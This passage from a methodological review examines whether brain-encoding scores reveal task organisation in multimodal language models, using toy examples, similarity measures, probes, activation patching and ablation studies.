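1. Generate artificial activity for some regions from the emotion hidden states and for others from the counting hidden states, using weights fitted to the real recordings.
2. Add noise until each voxel's noise ceiling matches its real one.
3. Fit all 13 instructions from scratch and draw the map.
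4. Count how often the right instruction wins.
5. Repeat the procedure with activity generated from the average of all 13 sets of hidden states. No region then has a right answer, so any apparent specialisation is false.

Passing such a test is necessary but not sufficient, because the artificial brain works like one of the candidate models. Avitan and Golan point out that the true model of a real brain is never among the candidates.

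### Three models with the same information

A small example shows how scores can hide a model's organisation. Imagine a film with eight clips that combine a tense or calm mood, few or many people, and an indoor or outdoor setting in every possible way. Each property has the value +1 or −1. The activity of one brain region follows the mood and that of another follows the headcount, without any noise. Three imaginary models represent each clip with 100 values, and each value is a copy of one of the three properties:

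| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values under the emotion question | 100 mood | 1 mood, 99 setting | 90 mood, 10 headcount |
| Values under the counting question | 100 headcount | 1 headcount, 99 setting | 10 mood, 90 headcount |
| Emotion question, score in mood region | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Emotion question, score in headcount region | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Counting question, score in mood region | 0 | 0 | 1 |
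| Counting question, score in headcount region | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average cosine similarity of a clip's two vectors | 0 | 0.99 | 0.20 |

Models 1 and 2 have the same four scores, so their maps of winning instructions would be identical. Yet every value in model 1 depends on the question, while 99 of the 100 values in model 2 represent the setting regardless of the question. The scores match because the regression weights the one useful value in model 2 as heavily as necessary and ignores the other 99.

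Model 3, conversely, has strong task structure, since changing the question switches 80 of its values from mood to headcount, but its hidden states under either question predict both regions perfectly. This is possible because both properties are always present and the regression can amplify the weaker one. A researcher who looked only at the scores would conclude that the question makes no difference. Here a large change of emphasis leaves separately fitted scores unchanged, as do constant shifts and rotations of the hidden states. With noisy data and a ridge penalty, the weaker property would score somewhat lower, but the difference could be small.

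RSA distinguishes the three models because it does not reweight their values. Under the emotion question, the model's table of clip similarities correlates with the mood region's table at 1.00 for model 1, −0.16 for model 2 and 0.99 for model 3. With these eight clips, unrelated tables correlate at −0.17, so model 2 does not match the region by this measure.

The single value in model 2 still matters more than the other 99 if the model reads its answer from that value. Neither the encoding score nor the similarity table shows whether the model uses it, so a researcher also needs interventions.

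### Flexible mapping and dimensionality

In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) found a real case that resembles model 2. They used recordings from macaques that saw objects on random backgrounds. A popular benchmark treats these recordings as a test of object recognition. They fitted the regression as usual, then tested it on 168 pairs of images that showed the same object on different backgrounds. When the networks received a different background from the one the monkey had seen, all four networks' scores fell by more than half. Much of the score therefore came from something other than the object.

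The emotion instruction's score could likewise come from information the hidden states retain about the setting, such as a bar or a bedroom. A researcher could check this by testing the fitted weights on pairs of clips that show the same mood in different settings.

Flexible mapping also favours representations that vary in many directions, because these give the regression more features to combine. *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* (Elmoznino and Bonner, 2024) found that networks with higher-dimensional image representations tended to predict held-out brain responses better, in both monkey recordings and human fMRI. An instruction that makes hidden states more varied might therefore raise scores across the cortex, even if the extra variety is unrelated to the task.

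Dimensionality is only part of the explanation. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, split the prediction error of ridge regression into contributions from each direction in which a model's representations vary:

error = *W*₁*E*₁ + *W*₂*E*₂ + *W*₃*E*₃ + …

Here *W*ᵢ is the share of the brain response that lies along direction *i*, and *E*ᵢ measures how much of that share the regression fails to predict. *E*ᵢ is smaller when the model varies strongly along that direction or there are more training data. *W*ᵢ depends on whether the model varies along the directions related to the brain region's response.

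Different combinations of shares and failures can give the same error. With two directions, for example, shares of 0.5 and 0.5 and failures of 0.1 and 0.3 give an error of 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and failures of 0.15 and 0.65 give the same error, 0.135 + 0.065 = 0.20. Canatar and colleagues found such differences among 516 stages of 32 vision networks, many of which predicted visual cortex about equally well.

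They also combined the *W* values of one representation with the *E* values of another to see which accounted for a better score. Trained networks outperformed untrained ones mainly because their directions matched the brain response better, so dimensionality alone cannot explain the benefit of training. The same swap would help compare instructions. If the emotion instruction scores higher than the counting instruction in a region because of its *W* values, its hidden states match that region more specifically. If the gain comes from its *E* values, the more likely explanation is a general change in how strongly the hidden states vary.

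The score also depends on the brain data used to fit the regression. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) evaluated more than 600 vision models on eight sets of recordings. Architectures whose scores differed clearly after little training had similar scores after extensive training. Fitting the regression on more brain data affected the score more than training the models for longer.

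A flexible mapping is still reasonable, because we shouldn't expect any single number in a hidden state to correspond exactly to a voxel, and even two people's brains do not match unit for unit. A compromise is to limit how many of the model's numbers the regression can use. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) reports that trained networks stood out more clearly from networks with random weights under such a limit. Another check is to fit the regression on a random tenth of the numbers. Model 1's score would stay at 1, while model 2's would drop to 0 nine times out of ten.

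### Whether another similarity measure would help

Replacing regression with a stricter measure may help, since RSA separated the three imaginary models. In experiments by Han and colleagues, centred kernel alignment (CKA), a relative of RSA that does not fit weights to each unit, identified the right architecture every time, although some wrong ones came close.

Such measures can miss differences in organisation too. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. In half of them, an additional training objective grouped the units into clusters, each specialised for one digit. Both types reached about 98.5 per cent accuracy. The table compares each type with the ordinary networks:

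| Measure of similarity | Ordinary networks | Clustered networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Organisation of the units | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The last measure, which compares the units by which images they respond to, shows a large difference that RSA and CKA do not detect. As a result of this difference, the clustered networks relied on more separate pathways for each digit and recognised heavily blurred images slightly less well. Someone who reads that a model is organised by task might picture a network like these, but clustered by task instead of by digit. RSA would not distinguish it from an unclustered network.

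Agreement between measures is therefore limited reassurance. In an fMRI study of scene perception, *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), RSA and CKA results correlated at 0.91 across brain areas. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) found that three measures ranked 27 representations similarly, but changing how distances were computed reversed the conclusion in four of five comparisons. Researchers who report several measures should also vary other analysis choices, such as how distances are computed.

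*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives the best theoretical argument that the choice of measure matters less than it seems. It proves that, under certain conditions, two networks that match after a linear transformation at two successive layers must also match unit by unit. This is because each unit applies a nonlinear function to its input, for example by setting negative values to zero. If the two networks contain the same information at one layer but divide it differently among their units, the nonlinear function produces different results, and their next layers no longer match.

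The theorem covers only units that the task needs. If a task requires at least *m* nonlinear units in a layer of *d* units, the share of matched units is at least *m*/*d*. In a layer of 100 units, that minimum is 90 per cent for a hard task that requires 90 units, but only 5 per cent for an easy task that requires five. The low minimum for easy tasks may be why the digit networks could differ so much.

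Yamins and Nayebi also point to the order in which layers match brain areas. Early layers of vision networks tend to predict early visual areas best, and deep layers tend to best predict higher areas. High dimensionality alone would not produce this order.

This argument is hard to apply to the instruction studies. Counting the people in a clip is unlikely to require most of a model's 4,096 numbers per token. The theorem also requires a transformation that preserves everything in the first network's layer, whereas an encoding model can discard most of the hidden state, as it does with the 99 setting values in model 2. Also predicting the hidden states from the brain recording would show how much of the model has no counterpart in the recording, although noise and passive viewing would lower this reverse score too.

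### Complex features that take up little variance

Some features are hard to detect even though the model depends on them. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to compute two properties of its input, one a simple linear function and the other a complicated nonlinear one. The network computed both perfectly on new examples, and its last step was the same for both. Yet in the layer before this step, the linear property accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance and the nonlinear one for about 5 per cent.

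This imbalance distorts comparisons. When networks were compared using RSA, one that computed both properties looked very similar to one that computed only the simple property and very different from one that computed only the complex property. In another comparison, networks trained on the same complex tasks looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on simpler tasks.

Simple features take up more of the variance in a network's representations than complex ones for two main reasons. First, networks usually learn simple features earlier, and features learned early take up more variance. Training the network on the complex feature first narrowed the gap. Second, a complex feature can be computed in several ways that no linear transformation can turn into each other, so its variance is spread over more directions. The original experiments, in *Learned feature representations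 are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), also found that representations are biased towards features that are common in the training data and are affected by a feature's position in the network's output.

Under the film study's instructions, the number of people could account for most of the variance in the hidden states, and the influence of an early event on later ones for little, even if the model answers questions about both correctly. The ridge penalty and the image study's principal component analysis would then both reduce the weaker feature's contribution to the predictions. Similar scores for two instructions are therefore weak evidence that the model treats them alike.

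If brains have the same bias, it also affects the noise ceiling. Lampinen and colleagues point out that two people may compute the same complex feature in ways that leave one person's brain activity unable to predict the other's. A ceiling based on predicting one person's activity from other people's, like the main one for Movie10, would count that part of the activity as noise. A model could then reach the ceiling without representing the feature.

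None of this makes a positive result false, because the simple property did affect the network's behaviour, and two networks that both compute it do have something in common. Lampinen and colleagues accept that such analyses can reveal part of how a system works, and doubt only that they can reveal all of it. As model 2 shows, regression can also detect a weak feature more easily than RSA can, provided that the penalty and the reduction in dimensions preserve that feature. Trying several penalties and keeping all 4,096 dimensions for a subset of voxels would show whether the low-variance directions in an instruction's representations raise its score.

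### Comparing profiles across brain regions

The argument for task structure depends on regional specialisation. The emotion hidden states should predict regions that process emotion, and should predict other regions less well. A high score in one region tests only the first half of this claim.

Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues developed a method that tests both halves, alignment pattern analysis, in *Only Brains Align with Brains*. They used fMRI recordings of ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos, and 47 image and video models. The method has four steps:

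1. Take one person's activity in a region, such as the primary visual cortex (V1), and compare it with another person's activity in each of the visual regions. The resulting list of scores is the region's profile.
2. Repeat this for many pairs of people to obtain a reference profile.
3. Compare one layer of a model with the same list of regions to obtain the model's profile.
4. Compute the correlation between the two profiles.

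With invented scores for three regions, the comparison might look like this:

| Source of the prediction | V1 | Intermediate visual area | Face region | Correlation with V1's profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 of another person | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | – |
| Model X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| Model Y | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.00 |

Both models have the same score for V1, but model Y matches the face region as well as it matches V1. Höfling and colleagues use V1 to explain the intuition behind the method. They say a good model of V1 should not linearly predict higher visual areas, because those areas have more complex features.

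In the recordings, the profiles were very similar across people but differed between regions. They also resembled the density of nerve-fibre connections between regions, measured in 1,065 other people, though only six regions showed a resemblance above chance. The profiles therefore seem to be a stable property of the brain.

Many models were practically tied for best in a given region, with scores within the uncertainty of the top score. But their profiles differed sharply, and no model's profile matched a region's as well as another person's did. The V-JEPA 2 video models had the highest scores overall, yet their profiles matched those of most regions poorly. Requiring a good profile match as well as a good score removed most of the tied models.

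Höfling and colleagues base these results mainly on representational similarity analysis (RSA). With regression, the best models already predicted nearly every region at least as well as another person's brain did.

A weakness of this method is that correlation does not measure the size of the differences between regions. A model with scores of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88 would also have a correlation of 1.00 with V1's profile, even though it hardly distinguishes the regions. Researchers should therefore report the correlation together with the slope of the profile, or the difference between its highest and lowest scores.

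To apply the method to instructions, a researcher would start with a region such as the middle frontal gyrus, where the emotion instruction scored highest in more voxels than any other instruction. The researcher would compute the region's profile from pairs of the film study's four participants, and a profile for each of the 13 instructions. If the emotion hidden states specifically resemble this region, their profile should match the region's better than the other 12 do. Subtracting the instructions' average profile before the comparison would remove what they have in common, such as higher scores in visual areas. Comparing profiles tests a more specific prediction than mapping the highest-scoring instruction in each voxel, because a generally better instruction would raise the whole profile without changing its shape.

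A matching profile would support the claim that the model's hidden states under an instruction resemble activity in a particular brain region. It would not show that the task causes the resemblance, because the content of the answers could produce much the same profile.

### Ranking, rejecting and predicting

Researchers can still use encoding scores to choose the best predictor for planning an experiment, because that choice does not depend on how the model is organised. Scores can also be evidence against a hypothesis. In the toy example, model 1 scores 0 in the headcount region, which shows that its hidden states under the emotion question contain no linear information about how many people there are. This is enough to reject the hypothesis that the model always counts people in a linearly readable form.

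Rejecting a model requires more care with real data, because a low score may come from noise, too little training data, a nonlinear code or, in Movie10, the viewers having no task. Rejection is safest when another model, fitted in the same way to the same voxels, predicts them well.

Testing models on new types of stimuli is a more effective way to reject wrong ones. In a simulated zebrafish whose neural circuit was fully known, *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) found that the models with the best scores on ordinary test data failed on unfamiliar types of stimuli because they had learned statistical shortcuts instead of the circuit. Avitan and Golan similarly recommend stimuli on which the candidate models disagree. For instructions, suitable clips would vary mood and the number of people independently.

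TRIBE v2 replaces the usual linear regression with a transformer that combines representations from several pretrained models, and d'Ascoli and colleagues report that it clearly outperforms linear encoding models. In four datasets not used in its training, its predictions were closer to the group's average response than most individual participants' recordings were. This makes it useful when prediction is the goal, such as when trying out an experiment before paying for scanner time. But the transformer can reorganise the pretrained models' representations, which would be a drawback for anyone who wanted to know how one of those models organises them.

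In *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) built another predictive system from models that process video, sound and text together. In November 2026, it led a public leaderboard for predicting brain responses to unfamiliar kinds of film. They still write that a high encoding score does not establish "structural or mechanistic alignment", and they use interventions to test for such alignment.

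## Checking the result with interventions inside the model

Brain recordings are not needed to test whether a model organises its hidden states by task. A researcher can check whether the hidden states still identify the task when the instructions are reworded, and whether changing those states makes the model switch tasks. Removing the task information from the hidden states and refitting the encoding model then shows whether the brain score depends on that information.

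### Reading the task with a probe

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts one property from a model's hidden states. Here it predicts the task, such as counting or judging emotion, from one vector. The film study used a single wording per task, so a probe could classify every example correctly from the wording alone.

The crossed instructions prevent this. The researcher trains the probe on wording A and tests it on wording B, with photographs not used in training. A probe that has learned only the wording should then be right about half the time, which is chance for two tasks. Training on questions about people and testing on questions about animals similarly rules out that the probe relies on the topic. The vectors should again come from the last prompt token or a fixed answer, so that the model's answers do not reveal the task.

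A probe can also succeed through shortcuts in the labels. Hewitt and Liang's control trains the same probe on arbitrary labels and compares the two accuracies. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) applied this control to probes that seemed to read the typical colour of objects from text-only models. The right colour was among the probes' top ten predictions more than 82 per cent of the time, but the control showed that the probes were relying on how common each colour was.

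Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, applied probes to Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, two of the model families in the film study. They put the question before the picture so that the hidden states of the picture's tokens could depend on the question. Each picture contained three coloured shapes, and the probes predicted whether a shape was relevant to a question such as "How many shapes are red in the image?"

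Accuracy started near chance in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late ones. It stayed at chance in every layer when the model received an empty prompt, a description of all the shapes, or a description of shapes that were not in the picture. The answer's wording cannot explain this result, because the model had not yet written an answer.

A probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) points out that a unit can be highly active for a language without contributing to the model's performance in it. Nor does a failed probe show that the information is absent. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, Nadaf could steer the model towards correct answers that a standard decoding method did not find at any layer. A nonlinear probe found them in only five of those ten.

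### Patching one task into another

Activation patching tests whether the model uses a hidden state, by copying it from one run of the model into another. For the counting and emotion instructions, it works as follows:

1. Give the model a picture of three people with the counting instruction, and save the hidden state of the last prompt token at one layer.
2. Give it a picture of five people with the emotion instruction.
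3. At the same layer and token, replace the hidden state with the saved one.
4. Let the model continue and read its answer.

If the model answers "five", it is now counting the people in the second picture, so the patch has transferred the task. If it answers "three", the patch has transferred the answer for the first picture. If it answers "tense", the patch has had no visible effect. A patch from another picture with the emotion instruction should leave the model judging emotion. A patch from a reworded counting instruction should work as well as the original.

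Researchers developed the method on text-only models. Hendel and colleagues introduced task vectors in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023). They gave a model a few examples, such as countries with their capitals, and saved the hidden state at the last token. They then inserted that state into the model as it processed a prompt without examples. Todd and colleagues (2024) built similar "function vectors" from the outputs of a few attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens.

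Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, tested whether such vectors work across text and images. They took a vector from five text examples, such as "Greece: Athens", and inserted it while the model processed a picture, such as a flag, with no other indication of the task. The table gives the average accuracy over six tasks. Always giving the most common answer from the examples would score 0.14.

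| Model | Text examples in the prompt | Task vector from text examples |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Idefics2 | 0.18 | 0.51 |

A single vector worked better than the examples themselves, partly because the models often ignored the examples and captioned the picture instead. With picture examples in the prompt, Idefics2 scored 0.43.

Vectors from a written instruction worked about as well as vectors from five examples. Typing errors in the instruction had little effect, with accuracy falling from 0.39 to 0.35 after two swaps of neighbouring letters. This is a weak test of whether wording matters, because each task had only one instruction.

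Luo and colleagues also patched one question about a picture into a prompt that already contained another. This comes closest to switching a model from emotion to counting. Idefics2 attempted the new question in 36 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent when the new question was in the system prompt, which holds general instructions. The patch may have failed in the other cases because later tokens could draw on the original question.

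The task vectors seem to come largely from the language model that each multimodal model was built from. For the same examples, LLaVA's vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with those of its original language model, and Idefics2's had 0.89, compared with 0.58 for mismatched vectors. The language models' vectors also worked on pictures at least as well as the multimodal models' own vectors. If the same is true of the models in the film study, much of their task structure may have formed before they were trained on images and video.

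These results concern the last token before a short answer, whereas the image and film studies average hidden states over an entire answer. A clear task vector at one token can contribute little to that average. In Luo and colleagues' analysis of Idefics2, the last token's hidden state reflected the input for roughly the first half of the layers, the task for the next 40 per cent, and the answer for the last 10 per cent. To apply their result to brain scores, a researcher would also have to patch the answer tokens, at the layer used for the encoding model.

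### Wording, tuning and relevance

Nadaf tests wording most broadly, using 12 tasks, eight wordings per task and six text-only models. For the tasks that worked best in the base version of Llama, accuracy fell by less than 0.10 when a vector came from one wording and the test used another. Once the task was known, cosine similarity between the vectors hardly helped predict how well they transferred. The paraphrase check in the study of longer film clips relies on cosine similarity, so adding a patching test would be useful.

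The wording of an instruction still matters in some models. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines a robot controlled partly by a Qwen model. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning altered the model's output and then the robot's actions. Replacing the altered output with the output from the standard wording corrected the robot's actions.

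Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended Todd and colleagues' task-vector method from examples to instructions. When the prompt contained no instruction, adding the resulting vector raised accuracy in the best text-only models from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent. The vectors were much more effective in instruction-tuned models, but vectors from a tuned model could also steer its base checkpoint. Tuning may therefore teach a model more about forming a task representation from an instruction than about using one.

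Davidson and colleagues also found that instructions and examples mostly rely on different attention heads. Of the 20 most important heads for each, seven were the same in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Luo and colleagues found similar vectors for instructions and examples. Both findings can hold if different heads contribute similar information, but the same task may also have more than one representation, depending on how the user specifies it.

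Song and colleagues found a more general signal. They averaged the difference between a shape's hidden states when it was relevant to the question and when it was not. Adding this average difference to an irrelevant shape's hidden states could make the model count the shape. The intervention succeeded in about 60 per cent of counting cases and nearly always in the other two tasks. It outperformed random vectors of the same length, worked on photographs and usually transferred between tasks.

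This transfer means that the vector marks relevance in general and does not distinguish between tasks. A second result from Song and colleagues bears more directly on task structure. Asking the model to focus on shape strengthened its representation of each object's shape much more than that of its colour, and asking about colour did the reverse. These changes depend on the picture, so they can affect a separately fitted encoding score, which a constant task signal cannot do.

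### Finding and disabling specialised units

Neuroscientists find specialised brain regions with functional localisers, which compare activity in two conditions that differ mainly in the function of interest. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied this method to text-only models, using 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words. They treated every number in the hidden state at every layer as a unit, which gives 131,072 units in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They then selected the units that responded more strongly to sentences and set them to zero.

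Disabling the selected units, only 0.125 per cent of the total, clearly lowered performance on three language benchmarks, while disabling the same number of random units had little effect. With 1 per cent disabled, models continued "The quick brown fox" with nonsense. The selected units also predicted activity in the human language network better than random units did, but only when the regression used a small share of the model's units.

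The method worked less well for functions closer to the film instructions. AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialised units for demanding reasoning in three of ten models, and for understanding other people's beliefs in four. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested 11 language models and five vision-language models. Disabling the most responsive units did no more damage than disabling random ones. Disabling units selected for arithmetic even affected answers to questions about beliefs more than disabling units selected for beliefs did.

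The units behind the language result may simply be outliers whose removal damages the model in general, according to *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025). Setting a unit to its average value disrupts the model less than setting it to zero, which may be far outside the unit's normal range. A researcher who finds "emotion units" in a multimodal model should also check that the model can still count when those units are disabled.

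### Removing information and refitting the encoding model

A researcher can connect these tests to the brain by removing information from the hidden states, fitting a new encoding model, and measuring how much the score falls. Oota, Gupta and Toneva (2022), in *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models*, did this with two text-only models, BERT and GPT-2, and recordings of 18 people listening to a story. They removed six properties one at a time, including sentence length, the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree, and tense.

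They used the residual method to subtract the information in each property's labels. Probing confirmed that this information was then harder to read. In BERT, average probe accuracy for tree depth fell from 77 to 42 per cent. Removing any of the six properties significantly lowered the brain score, while removing randomly generated labels did not. Substantial brain alignment remained even after they removed all six.

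The probe check has a weakness. After removal, the probe identified whether the subject was singular or plural with 52 per cent accuracy, below the 83 per cent that the study lists as chance. A new probe could reach chance by always guessing the more common label, so the low figure suggests the old probe no longer fit the altered hidden states. Training a new probe after removal would be a better test.

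This procedure cannot simply use the instruction as its label. Tense changes during a story, but the instruction is the same for every clip. A regression on a constant label would remove only the constant task signal, which standardising removes anyway, so the encoding score could not fall. The researcher has to find directions along which the instruction changes the response to particular clips:

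1. For each training clip, subtract the hidden state under the emotion instruction from the one under the counting instruction. Use the same answer text for both and average over several wordings.
2. Subtract the average of these differences over all clips.
3. Use principal component analysis to find the few directions in which the remaining differences vary most.
4. Remove these directions from every hidden state and refit the encoding model.

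If the columns of *D* are these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the last step is

*h*′ = *h* − *D*(*D*ᵀ*h*)

Removing the directions from each token and then averaging gives the same vector as removing them from the average. The researcher can therefore make the same change in the running model and in the data for the encoding model. The answer text should stay fixed for the brain score, because otherwise the altered model may write a different answer, which could itself lower the score.

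Random directions used as a control must remove as much variance as the task directions. Suppose five task directions contain 10 per cent of the variance in vectors of 4,096 numbers. Five random directions contain on average only about 5/4,096 of the variance, or 0.12 per cent, so removing them would hardly affect any score. A fairer control is to draw random combinations of the strongest principal components until they also contain 10 per cent. A second control is to remove directions that separate two wordings of the same task.

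With invented numbers, the result might be as follows:

| Region | Original score | Task directions removed | Matched random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion region | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Early visual cortex | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The drop specific to the task directions is 0.05 in the emotion region and zero in early visual cortex. A drop of the same size in every region would suggest general damage to the model.

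*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how severely an intervention can damage a model's general abilities. The study used six text-only models and brain recordings of 112 people who heard *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. Zeroing 1 per cent of a group of parameters important for all three languages lowered the encoding correlation by 60.32 per cent. But it also raised one Qwen model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 6.75 to almost 3.8 million. A model that can no longer process language would predict brain activity badly whatever the removed parameters did.

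Cui and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest varying how much is removed and comparing lesions that damage language ability equally. Their language-specific lesions are more informative because they largely preserved the models' overall function, and each lowered the score most for native speakers of the matching language.

Specialising a model can produce a similar pattern without damaging the model. Sourati and Wu (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, adapted language models to particular cognitive domains. Each expert model predicted the matching brain system better than the other experts did, while overall accuracy hardly changed. Changes that were unrelated to cognition, or that affected only the surface of the text, had no comparable effect.

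### What the four possible results support

No published study seems to have combined these tests for an instruction-tuned multimodal model. A researcher could remove the task directions, then measure how well the model performs the task and how well its hidden states predict activity in the relevant brain region. A change in either measure would count as evidence only if it were larger than the change caused by removing the matched random directions.

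| Task performance | Brain score | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The model uses these directions for the task, and they contain information that helps to predict the region. |
| Falls | Stays the same | The model uses these directions for the task, but the brain score does not depend on them. |
| Stays the same | Falls | The brain score depends on information that the model does not need for the task. |
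| Stays the same | Stays the same | The directions may be wrong, or other directions may contain the same information. |

If removing the emotion directions lowers both the model's performance on the emotion task and its brain score, the evidence favours the film study's interpretation, especially if the model still counts as well as before and the brain score falls mainly in the expected region. The directions might still represent something simpler that the task depends on and the region responds to, such as facial expressions. Clips that convey emotion through voices alone would help test this.

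If an intervention lowers the model's task performance but not its brain score, that would show that the model is organised by task, perhaps strongly, and that the brain score was a poor test of this. This result is likely with Movie10, because the viewers had no task.

A fall in only the brain score would be the strongest evidence against the film study's interpretation. The model's representations under the emotion instruction might predict a region's activity because they include more detail about faces and rooms, even though the model can judge the mood without that detail.

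If neither changes, the researcher should remove more directions before drawing a conclusion, because a linear regression can often recover the missing information from correlated features, and the model may have another way to reach the answer. The researcher should also treat a result as unchanged only if the change is smaller than a limit set in advance. With four participants, even a sizeable effect could be non-significant.

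### Damage and unnatural states

Removing one kind of information from a model can also remove information correlated with it. In the story Oota and colleagues used for their language study, sentences with plural subjects also tended to have plural objects. Removing information about the object lowered the probe's accuracy for the subject from 94 to 71 per cent. In films, tense scenes may be darker and louder than calm ones, so removing mood could also remove brightness and volume.

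The best protection is a double dissociation, in which removing one set of directions harms only the first task and removing another harms only the second. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports this pattern for familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Removing the directions for either kind of task largely spared the other.

Patching has a different problem, which is that it may create a state the model never produces on its own. After a patch, one token represents counting while the rest of the prompt is still about emotion. A large steering vector can push the hidden state even further from its normal range. Nadaf cites work by Makelov and colleagues showing that steering can act through pathways that are normally dormant. The vector may then change the model's response through a mechanism that the model doesn't use when it follows an ordinary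 instruction.

Researchers can reduce this risk by using states from real runs, keeping changes small, and checking that the patched state is no further from the average than ordinary states. They should also choose the layer and steering strength using separate data, as Song and colleagues did. Nadaf reports the highest accuracy found across all layers and strengths, which makes steering look somewhat more reliable than it would with settings fixed in advance.

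### What the brain score adds

Patching is quick for anyone with access to the model's weights. In a speed test by Luo and colleagues, a patched query took 0.2 seconds. At that speed, 1,000 queries at each of 32 layers would take less than two hours. Public brain recordings are free, but they rarely include the tasks of interest, and new recordings take hours of scanning per person.

Patching is also more direct because it tests whether a hidden state makes the model perform a task, whereas an encoding score measures whether the state helps predict a person's brain activity. Once probes and interventions have clearly shown whether the model organises its hidden states by task, a brain score adds little on that question.

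The brain score is still needed to test whether a model and a brain make similar distinctions. It may also help find information that nobody has thought to label, which was part of Toneva and Wehbe's original reason for using brain recordings. A researcher could remove from the model the directions that best predict a brain region's activity and see which abilities get worse. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) tested a related idea by training some text-only models to predict brain activity poorly while preserving their ability to model language. These models did worse on linguistic tasks than control models that had kept their brain alignment.
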